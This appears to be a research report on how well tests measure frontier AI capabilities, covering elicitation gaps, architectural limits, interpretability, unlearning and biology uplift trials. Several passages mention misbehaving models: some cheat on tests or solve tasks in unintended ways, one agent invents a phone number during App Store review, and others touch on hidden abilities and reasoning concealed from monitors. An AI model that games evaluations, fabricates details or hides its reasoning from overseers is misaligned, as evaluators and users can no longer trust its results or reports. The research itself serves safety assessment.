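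The value of repeated answers also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when testers told the model whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they did not. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked, while someone following a model's advice on a laboratory procedure may wait much longer to find out. A test without feedback may therefore underestimate a model more in cybersecurity than in biology.

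#### The case of the Erdős problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures, which a model has to prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. With one attempt and $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a total cost of roughly $20,000. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought the totals to five problems solved and more than $220,000 spent.

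The solutions to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so none would have fit within the original limit. Astra solved the first two problems in all ten of its attempts. This suggests that the budget, more than luck, kept Astra from solving the other three the first time, although it had only three or four attempts at each. Epoch also made 172 attempts at other problems, all of which failed.

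Even five may understate Astra's mathematical ability. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. That total counts everyone's solutions, so it does not measure Astra's elicitation gap.

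#### Gains and costs compared

| Model and test | What changed | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | New scaffold, then ten attempts | 5% | 71%, then 100% | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, AI research test | Several attempts counted | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | Not stated |
| GPT-5 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | Results of two runs combined | 13% | 17% | Not stated |
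| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | Reasoning kept, history summarised | 13.3% | 38.3% | A sixth of the output tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 at "max" setting | Developer's memory features | 62.7% | 98.6% | Fell from $26,098 to $17,332 |
| Leading models, AISI security tasks | Larger token budget | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 20 times the token limit |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | Larger budgets, more attempts, varied setups | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 | Rose from about $20,000 to over $220,000 |

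Cost is a poor measure of how hard testers tried. Astra's better result on ARC-AGI-3 cost less than its worse one. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Developing the app took $25 of the $1,000 total, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

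The agent also needed help once, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. Kapoor and colleagues favour letting people step in like this when evaluators want to know the most an agent can do, because an incidental obstacle can otherwise hide a capability. But this help makes it harder to say how much of the success belongs to the agent. Evaluators can seldom give it on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, so an agent's average score there may be far below what the agent could do with close attention.

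### Fine-tuning

All of these retests left the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes them, so a higher score may reflect new learning as well as existing ability.

Barnett and Thiergart note that improvements made after initial training have let some models perform like much larger ones. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposes measuring such gains by the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. If fine-tuning brings a model up to the score of a similar model trained with five times as much compute, the gain is fivefold. Evaluators can use this measure to compare fine-tuning with a new prompt or scaffold, but only on tasks where scores rise fairly steadily with training compute. An improvement that yields a fivefold gain on one task may yield a much smaller one on another.

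Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned them to be as capable as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The fine-tuned models still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger threshold in both areas.

With this design, OpenAI only had to argue that gpt-oss would stay below o3, a model it had already judged acceptable, so it did not need to find gpt-oss's absolute limit. The argument depends on that earlier judgement. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* objects that o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests, and that the company did not explain why it thought o3 lacked dangerous abilities. The argument also assumes that nobody outside the company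 will find a much better way to fine-tune gpt-oss.

### Are the gaps shrinking?

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought the abilities of future models might become easier to elicit, because developers would train the models to work as agents and the models would depend less on scaffolds, though they called this very uncertain. Since then, the gains from some kinds of effort have shrunk, while others have grown.

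McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. On all five benchmarks, splitting the budget tended to help newer models less than older ones. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. On two benchmarks, newer models also gained less from resubmitting answers, perhaps because they were right more often the first time. These trends are based on only six models.

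Longer attempts have become more useful. Until about November 2025, according to AISI, many models stopped improving early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Newer models can use far larger token budgets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

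A developer that gives each new model the same budget may therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones. This also distorts estimates of progress. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the growth trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper.

The gap does not grow indefinitely. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens when AISI first tested it. McFadyen and colleagues found that a later version levelled off on The Last Ones before reaching that limit, after completing a large share of the steps. The older Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, probably because it lacked the skill to get further. Large gaps seem most likely when a model is skilled enough to use extra effort and still has room to improve. A model approaching a danger threshold may well be in that position.

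### Which gains get published

The published cases are not a representative sample. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* calls its own examples cherry-picked. Glazunov and Brand, like OpenAI, wrote about tests they thought had underestimated what models could do. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said of reports of AI solving open problems that "[s]uccesses are announced and failures are not."

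Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two users got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem, and that Epoch then found three other models could sometimes solve it too. This is good evidence of what those models can do. But users who fail to get a solution are less likely to announce it, so such reports do not show how often extra effort succeeds.

Gains look smaller in studies that choose their tests in advance and report all the results. In McFadyen and colleagues' comparison, a larger budget raised scores by an average of less than 1.5 points on three of the five benchmarks. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agent a persistent memory, the ability to delegate work and an offline library of 476,000 papers. Neither this more elaborate agent nor the library had improved accuracy over a basic agent on an earlier benchmark of open conjectures.

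Some gains also shrink when the test or the scoring is stricter. In the second set of CyberSecEval 2 tests, GPT-4 Turbo first scored 76% with Naptime and twenty attempts. The score fell to 55% when Glazunov and Brand removed an easy solution that the designers had not intended. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with its best submission, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the only account of a long real-world test often comes from the people who ran it.

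Other large gains may never become public. A criminal who finds a better way to use a model has no reason to publish it, and a developer may keep the details of a dangerous result confidential. The average published gain could therefore be higher or lower than the actual gap on dangerous tasks.

### Are any gains regular enough to set a margin?

The most regular gains come from larger token budgets. In an example from AISI, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might score 30% with 50 million. That is 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would score about 35% with 100 million tokens.

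Such a forecast may be too high for very large token budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving with more tokens, but each increase eventually helped less, until starting again was a better use of tokens than continuing. If security tasks follow the same pattern, a straight-line forecast would overestimate the model, which is safer than underestimating it. AISI still treats it as an open question whether runs with small token budgets can predict the results of runs with large ones.

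An average gain across models is a less reliable guide than a model's own curve. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.7 points, plus or minus 11.0. A developer who added 11.7 points to every model's score would make the margin far too large for some models and far too small for others. The sample also had only twelve problems, so a single problem could shift the average noticeably.

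Gains from a new scaffold are harder to predict. Suppose an evaluator in August 2026 had used OpenAI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol to set a margin for Astra. Adding the same 25-point gain to Astra's 62.7% gives 87.7%, which is 11 points below the score ARC Prize measured with the other scaffold at the same setting. Multiplying 62.7% by the same factor gives an impossible 181%. This comparison is rough because the two results come from different sets of games. Extrapolating from spending would not have helped either, since Astra's cheapest run with the standard scaffold was also its best.

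Evaluators can underestimate a model's limit if they place it at the point where more tokens stop helping. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens increased the average score by only 0.3 points. But when McFadyen and colleagues set a pass mark, the pass rate was 50% for one long attempt and 78% for the best of ten shorter attempts with the same total budget.

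If the scaffold stays the same, a developer can therefore use the model's own curve to set a margin for larger budgets, and check the forecast by running a few tasks at the higher budget. For a new scaffold, the developer can rely only on a handful of published cases, with gains ranging from nothing to 80 points.

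## Evidence from a model's internals and training data

A new scaffold can raise a model's score unpredictably, but it does not change the network. If evaluators could derive a limit on the model's capabilities from how the network works or what it learned, they would not have to guess what the model might do with the next scaffold. Mahran's result about hidden abilities does not rule this out, because it concerns only what evaluators can learn from behaviour.

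### What a network can compute in one pass

Almost all large language models are *transformers*, networks that process every token of their input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A transformer makes one pass through these layers for each token it produces. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what a single pass can compute.

Their proof replaces the network with a circuit of gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. A longer input may require more gates, but their number grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of gates in which each uses the previous one's output, stays the same. The set of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

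The limit matters for tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose somebody hides a ball under one of five cups and then repeatedly swaps pairs of cups. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no single transformer can find the ball in one pass for games of every length. More parameters or better training might let a transformer follow longer games but would not remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include solving systems of linear equations and planning a sequence of actions.

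This is an upper bound, but it applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a model may solve short versions of the same problem easily. It also rules out only perfect accuracy, and a model that is usually right can still be dangerous. The specific examples depend on unproven conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has shown TC⁰ to be smaller than the set of all problems a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length).

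### How written steps raise the limit

The proof no longer applies once a model can read its own output. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each pass has to perform only one simple step. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) calculates how much such intermediate steps help.

They compared transformers with Turing machines, the simple theoretical computers that mathematicians use to measure how hard problems are. Let *n* be the length of the input and *t* the number of intermediate tokens the model may write. With a slightly generalised network design, a transformer can solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in *t* steps. A Turing machine can in turn reproduce the transformer's work in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps. The table shows the implications for different values of *t*. Its last row comes from Kolaitis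 and Sengupta's survey.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most the problems a Turing machine solves with memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | Every task that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as the cup game, and at most what a Turing machine solves in roughly *n*² steps |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
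| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Even a small increase in the number of chain-of-thought steps lets transformers solve new problems. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that for any reasonable budget *r* of at least *n* steps, and any ε above zero, transformers can solve some problems with about *r*¹⁺ᵋ steps that they cannot solve with *r*. Earlier comparisons with Turing machines implied only that *r*⁹ steps were more powerful than *r*. Le and colleagues lengthened the inputs with meaningless symbols, so that the same number of steps became a smaller power of the input's length. If *r*¹⁺ᵋ steps were no more powerful than *r*, this padding would show that *r*¹⁺²ᵋ steps were no more powerful either. Repeating the argument would eventually show the same for *r*⁹, which contradicts the earlier result.

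Evaluators therefore cannot prove a limit for one token budget and assume it holds for a larger one. Tools raise the limit further. In the cup game, a model that can run code only has to write a program that makes the computer follow the swaps. For an agent with a long token budget and a programming tool, the architecture rules out almost none of the capabilities that evaluators worry about.

Architectural limits are more useful for estimating how much a model can work out without writing anything down, which matters to developers who rely on reading a model's written reasoning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) calculates upper bounds on the longest chain of computation a model can perform between points that people can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the method to two Google models. The bound is 21,235 for Gemma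 4 26B A4B, a conventional transformer. For DiffusionGemma, which passes extra information between rounds of computation, it is 23,571 if people can interpret that information and 608,016 if they cannot. In the latter case, DiffusionGemma's design might allow 29 times as much hidden sequential work as Gemma 4's, but the figures do not show what the model would achieve with it.

A model can also improve without crossing any theoretical limit. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth stays within the complexity class TC⁰ when meaningless tokens are added to its input. But Redwood Research's *recent llms can use filler tokens* reports that filler such as a row of numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model answered without written reasoning.

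Banning written reasoning would also do little to limit what a model can recall. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written reasoning helped three models with mathematics but made almost no difference on MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam-style questions. A model that could recall dangerous facts would probably still recall them without writing out its reasoning.

### Reading a model's internal activity

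Training does not change a model's architecture, so researchers cannot use the architecture to determine what a particular model has learned. They look instead at the model's internal activity, which they can record as a long list of numbers, *h*.

A probe, like those for deception in the auditing game, checks the list for one kind of information. Researchers run the model on labelled examples and find weights *w* and a constant *b* that make *w* · *h* + *b* high for one label and low for the other. A probe can miss information because it reads the wrong layer, was trained on unsuitable examples or is too simple for the way the network stores the information. Even when a probe finds the information, the model may never use it.

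Researchers who do not know what to look for often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the activity down into more interpretable parts. They need one because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder computes

*W*₂ φ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ ≈ *h*

The matrix *W*₁ turns *h* into a much longer list of "features", and the function φ sets nearly all of them to zero. *W*₂ reconstructs the original activity from the few that remain. Software then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

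These labels describe an approximation of the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which the strongest features of a request concern growing a pathogen. After a small change of wording, they concern workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would let the request through.

They also searched for rewordings that changed the features as much as possible. In GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, replacing one word with a synonym preserved only about 11 of the 20 strongest features in an average layer, and rephrasing the whole sentence preserved about five. The sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B was more stable, preserving about 18 features after a one-word change and 14 after a full rephrasing. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself rather than the autoencoders, since the model predicted a different next word after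 21% of the one-word changes.

Another way to judge an approximation is to replace part of the model with it and see how well the model still works. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) did this with a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The researchers used a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. They scored each layer from 1, if the model predicted text as well as before, to 0, if it did as badly as with that part of the layer blanked out. The score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. Their crosscoder had only 1,536 features, so a larger one might do better.

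Complete explanations exist only for far smaller networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain neural networks, reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest of its test models that it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into a model with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it.

A model may be able to find a certain type of software flaw even if evaluators search its features for that ability and find no matching feature. The autoencoder may never have learned the relevant feature, especially if few of its training texts involved such flaws. The ability may also depend on activity that the reconstruction loses. Or the model may have no single feature for the ability because it combines ordinary skills, such as reading code and tracking values, when a task needs them. If nobody has thought of a capability, evaluators would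 not know which labels to look for.

Searching a model's internals or training data and finding no sign of a capability can still be useful evidence if the search fails for different reasons than behavioural tests do. If the search would reveal half of the capabilities that fine-tuning misses, and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing halves the remaining odds that the model has the capability. Researchers would first have to measure how often the search succeeds on models with planted capabilities.

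### From explanation to proof

A researcher who understood a network should be able to prove things about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on transformers with one layer and one attention head (the part that determines which tokens to use). Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

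There were about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could check every one, using roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model. They then looked for proofs that needed less computation. By studying the weights, they found that the models attended much more to larger numbers and copied the number they attended to. A proof that used part of this explanation needed only about 34 million operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95%. A proof that used more of the explanation took about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70%.

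The guarantee weakens because a proof must assume that every part of the network it does not explain causes the largest possible error. Small errors can then add up to a large one, even if they mostly cancel out in the real network. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in larger models.

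These proofs establish a minimum accuracy, whereas evaluators of dangerous capabilities need a maximum. In principle the method could supply one, since its general theorem allows any precisely defined score. Proving that a model fails at least 99% of the time also proves that it succeeds at most 1% of the time. But evaluators would have to define success exactly and specify how often each possible input occurs, which nobody can do for the prompts that attackers might write. A low average success rate would not rule out a rare prompt that works every time. And if the proof assumed that every unexplained component helped the model succeed, the maximum would probably be close to 100%.

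Later work has made the method more general, but it does not yet work on complete language models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade an explanation, since a more faithful one gives a tighter bound. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how researchers could derive a proof from a crosscoder instead of writing one by hand for each model. Its bounds are useful for individual parts of the network, but the errors are still too large to give a meaningful bound on the whole network. Ladner and Althoff can certify how far an autoencoder departs from a given layer under small changes to the input, but their software cannot yet handle a full model.

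*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, verifies a small circuit in a network the size of GPT-2. The circuit determines whether a quotation closes with a single or a double mark, and the proof covers 1,280 listed prompts. To make the proof possible, Somani removed some of the network's standard operations, replaced attention heads with short programs and retrained the parts that read the programs' output. The result therefore applies to the rebuilt network, not the original. On a similar task with brackets, Somani had to keep all 144 attention heads to reproduce the behaviour exactly.

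Researchers may make more progress if they accept estimates without guarantees. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights, without running the network, and is more efficient than testing it on random inputs. If this worked for language models, evaluators might be able to estimate very low success rates without the tens of thousands of trials that the rule of three requires. So far the method has been applied only to untrained networks, which have no learned capabilities to bound.

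### Controlling what a model learns

A developer can also limit what a model knows by removing certain material from the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes open-weight models trained on data that researchers had filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The models resisted later fine-tuning on such material, which is valuable because anyone can fine-tune published weights. However, they could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

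Filtering training data gives the developer evidence that behavioural tests cannot, because a model that has never seen a set of documents is much less likely to be failing to repeat them deliberately. The developer still has to test the model, because filters miss some texts and a model may work out missing facts from related ones. Filtering also gives only limited resistance to fine-tuning, since someone with enough text and computing power could carry out the missing training. A bound based on filtering should therefore state how much text and computing power an attacker would need, and whether the model has access to documents or a search tool.

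*Unlearning* is meant to achieve the same result after training. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the unwanted data. *Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (2025) says this guarantees that the data are gone but requires a lot of computation. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a single training run of Llama 2 70B took about 1.7 million GPU hours. Most researchers therefore adjust the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data.

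Knowledge that a model seems to have lost often comes back. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers tried to make a model forget a set of news articles. After unlearning, the model scored 40.2 on questions about them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on general conversations, which were unlikely to contain the articles, and the score rose to 58.1. They concluded that the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

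The fine-tuning also improved the model's general ability to answer questions, which could explain part of the gain. But its score rose by only 2.2 points on articles it was supposed to remember, versus 17.9 on those it was supposed to forget. Other teams have restored unlearned material by fine-tuning on a fraction of it, by changing a model's internal activity and by storing the weights less precisely. A low score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, as is a low score from a password-locked model.

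### Matching the evidence to the capability

A developer can choose among these kinds of evidence according to the claim it wants to make:

| Claim | Most suitable evidence | When the claim would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot solve long sequential problems in one pass | Proof from the architecture | It can write intermediate steps or use tools |
| The model does not know certain specialised facts | Filtered training data, plus tests | Someone supplies the facts in a prompt, through a search tool or by fine-tuning |
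| The model's success rate on a listed set of inputs is below a stated level | Proof from the weights, so far only for tiny or rebuilt networks | Someone uses an input that is not on the list |
| The model cannot find new software flaws | None of these | Not applicable |

The last claim is hard to support because the skill draws on general abilities. A developer could filter out texts about breaking into computers, but the model would still learn to read and write programs, which is much of what its customers want. The model's architecture doesn't rule out the skill either if it has tools and a large token budget. Evaluators therefore have to rely mainly on elicitation for cybersecurity and autonomous research. For rare biological knowledge, a developer that controls the training data can support a tighter bound, as long as users cannot supply the missing knowledge.

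## Trials with human users and other signs of overestimation

Weak scaffolds, small budgets and hidden abilities make a model look less capable than it is. Tests can also make it look more capable than it is, and adding a safety margin then increases the error. Much of the evidence of overestimation comes from biology, where models do very well on exam-style questions and researchers have tested how much they help people in practice. In a *human uplift trial*, one group of participants can use an AI model while another has only ordinary resources such as web search. The *uplift* is the improvement due to the model.

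Such trials can take months, and few developers had run them by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial by only one, Anthropic.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, four hours a day, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody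 taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

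Other results suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people had finished, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes both 1 and 2, the trial does not establish any uplift or rule out a doubling, although the researchers put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%.

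### How large an effect the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The rate they observed was much lower, and they calculate that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend a much stricter standard for such trials. They say a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because they consider missing a danger worse than raising a false alarm. By a standard approximation, a trial needs about 440 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6% with that reliability, and about 45 to detect a fivefold increase. Hong and colleagues had enough participants to detect a very large effect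 but far too few to detect a moderate one.

Vaccaro and colleagues also advise against citing "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend an *equivalence test*, in which researchers state beforehand how large an effect they would accept and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. The interval for Hong and colleagues' main outcome ends at 2.62, so it would have met a limit of a fivefold increase but not a twofold one. Whether nine completions are reassuring therefore depends on how much uplift a regulator would tolerate.

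### Trials with computer-based and written tasks

People using AI have done much better in trials that did not require laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.4.

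On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult practical questions, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the models' advantage. The trial's size is easy to overestimate, because only ten of the 57 participants answered the written and multiple-choice questions. Those ten alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 typically did one programming task each.

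In a trial described in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (the report that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the group with only basic internet resources, 42% for the group using Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group using Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

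Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that one of five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was 2.53, which the company considered too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. But the comparison group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, and no model could have reached the fivefold threshold in this trial.

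To test Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Nobody wrote a complete protocol. Protocols from the Mythos group averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the group using the older Opus 4.6. But in an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6. The groups were small and the earlier participants had four days instead of three, so differences of this size may be weak evidence about the models.

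| Trial | Participants | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based problems | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8–10 | Written plan | 25% of marks | 63% of marks |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Groups of 6–12 biologists | Written protocol | Significantly worse than with AI | 4.3 critical errors out of 18 |

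### Why the results differ

A model can write most of the answer to a written task by itself. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. In the Mythos Preview trial, the model working alone as an agent averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than the biologists it assisted. A trial that uses written tasks may mainly measure how much of the model's answer a person passes on. To check for this, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including a third condition in which the model works alone.

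One obvious explanation for the weak result was that laboratory work requires hands-on skill, or *tacit knowledge*. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching it than by reading about it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a second explanation, which is that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This finding comes from an analysis of the participants' transcripts by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The paper also presents models from 2026 as more accurate. This matters for forecasting because better models may help only a little if the main obstacle was clumsy technique, but if it was bad advice, part of the obstacle may already be gone. Finding out how much would require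 a trial with the newer models.

The novices may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. But novices who used the models more did not do noticeably better at cell culture.

Professional scientists report a similar contrast between desk work and laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the lab. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54% said AI was delivering value in regulatory documents and 1% said it was in laboratory work. These are opinions about legitimate research, but they make it less likely that the laboratory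 trial's result was a fluke.

### What makes test scores too high

Kapoor and colleagues point out that test questions often end up in training data, word for word or in close paraphrase, so a model may have seen the answers. Trials with people have a similar problem. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two of the public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early.

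Even if a model has not seen a test's questions, it may have practised on very similar ones. Kapoor and colleagues argue that if developers can specify a task precisely enough to grade it automatically, they can also train a model on it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 says that the company trained the model on both the public training and public test puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. The reported score comes from other puzzles that the model had not seen. It fairly measures how well the model solves puzzles of that type, but it probably overstates how well the model would handle an unfamiliar type.

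Grading errors can raise scores too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that better checks found nine more cases in which the model had solved web-search problems in unintended ways. Marking these as wrong lowered its score only from 74.72% to 74.01%. The effect can be larger when a model cheats extensively, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did in some tests. Faults in how tasks are specified and scored can raise or lower a score. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview reports that the company dropped a set of computational biology tasks from its assessments over concerns about such faults.

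A test's scoring rule may reward the wrong behaviour. On a multiple-choice medical exam, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher than one that answers "I don't know". Kapoor and colleagues note that such guessing makes a model worse at advising doctors.

Many biology tests also leave out the messy parts of laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that benchmarks built from figures in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations that scientists deal with every day. For *LabBench*, a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents records from real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the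 right next one.

This score may be too low. Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge, and each agent had only one attempt at each of the 20 tasks. A test that includes more of the practical work can therefore correct an inflated exam score but still leave an elicitation gap.

Kapoor and colleagues say that benchmarks in general can both overestimate and underestimate models. Benchmarks omit many of the complications of real work, which makes models look better, but incidental obstacles such as a usage limit or an awkward button can make them look worse. The researchers recommend using *open-world evaluations* alongside benchmarks, in which testers give an agent a few long tasks in real settings and study its work closely.

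These have their own weaknesses. One success shows that a task is feasible but not that the agent would usually complete it, and an agent with internet access may look up a solution instead of working it out. Studying a run closely can still reveal faults that a final score doesn't show. Kapoor and colleagues' agent, for example, got its app into the App Store but invented a phone number for Apple's review process. A grader that checked only whether the app was published would have missed this.

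### What overestimation costs

People lose useful help when a developer restricts a model that is less dangerous than it appears. The blogger Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biological questions triggers a switch from Anthropic's Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8. A biologist with a harmless question then gets a worse answer, even if the stronger model could not have helped an attacker.

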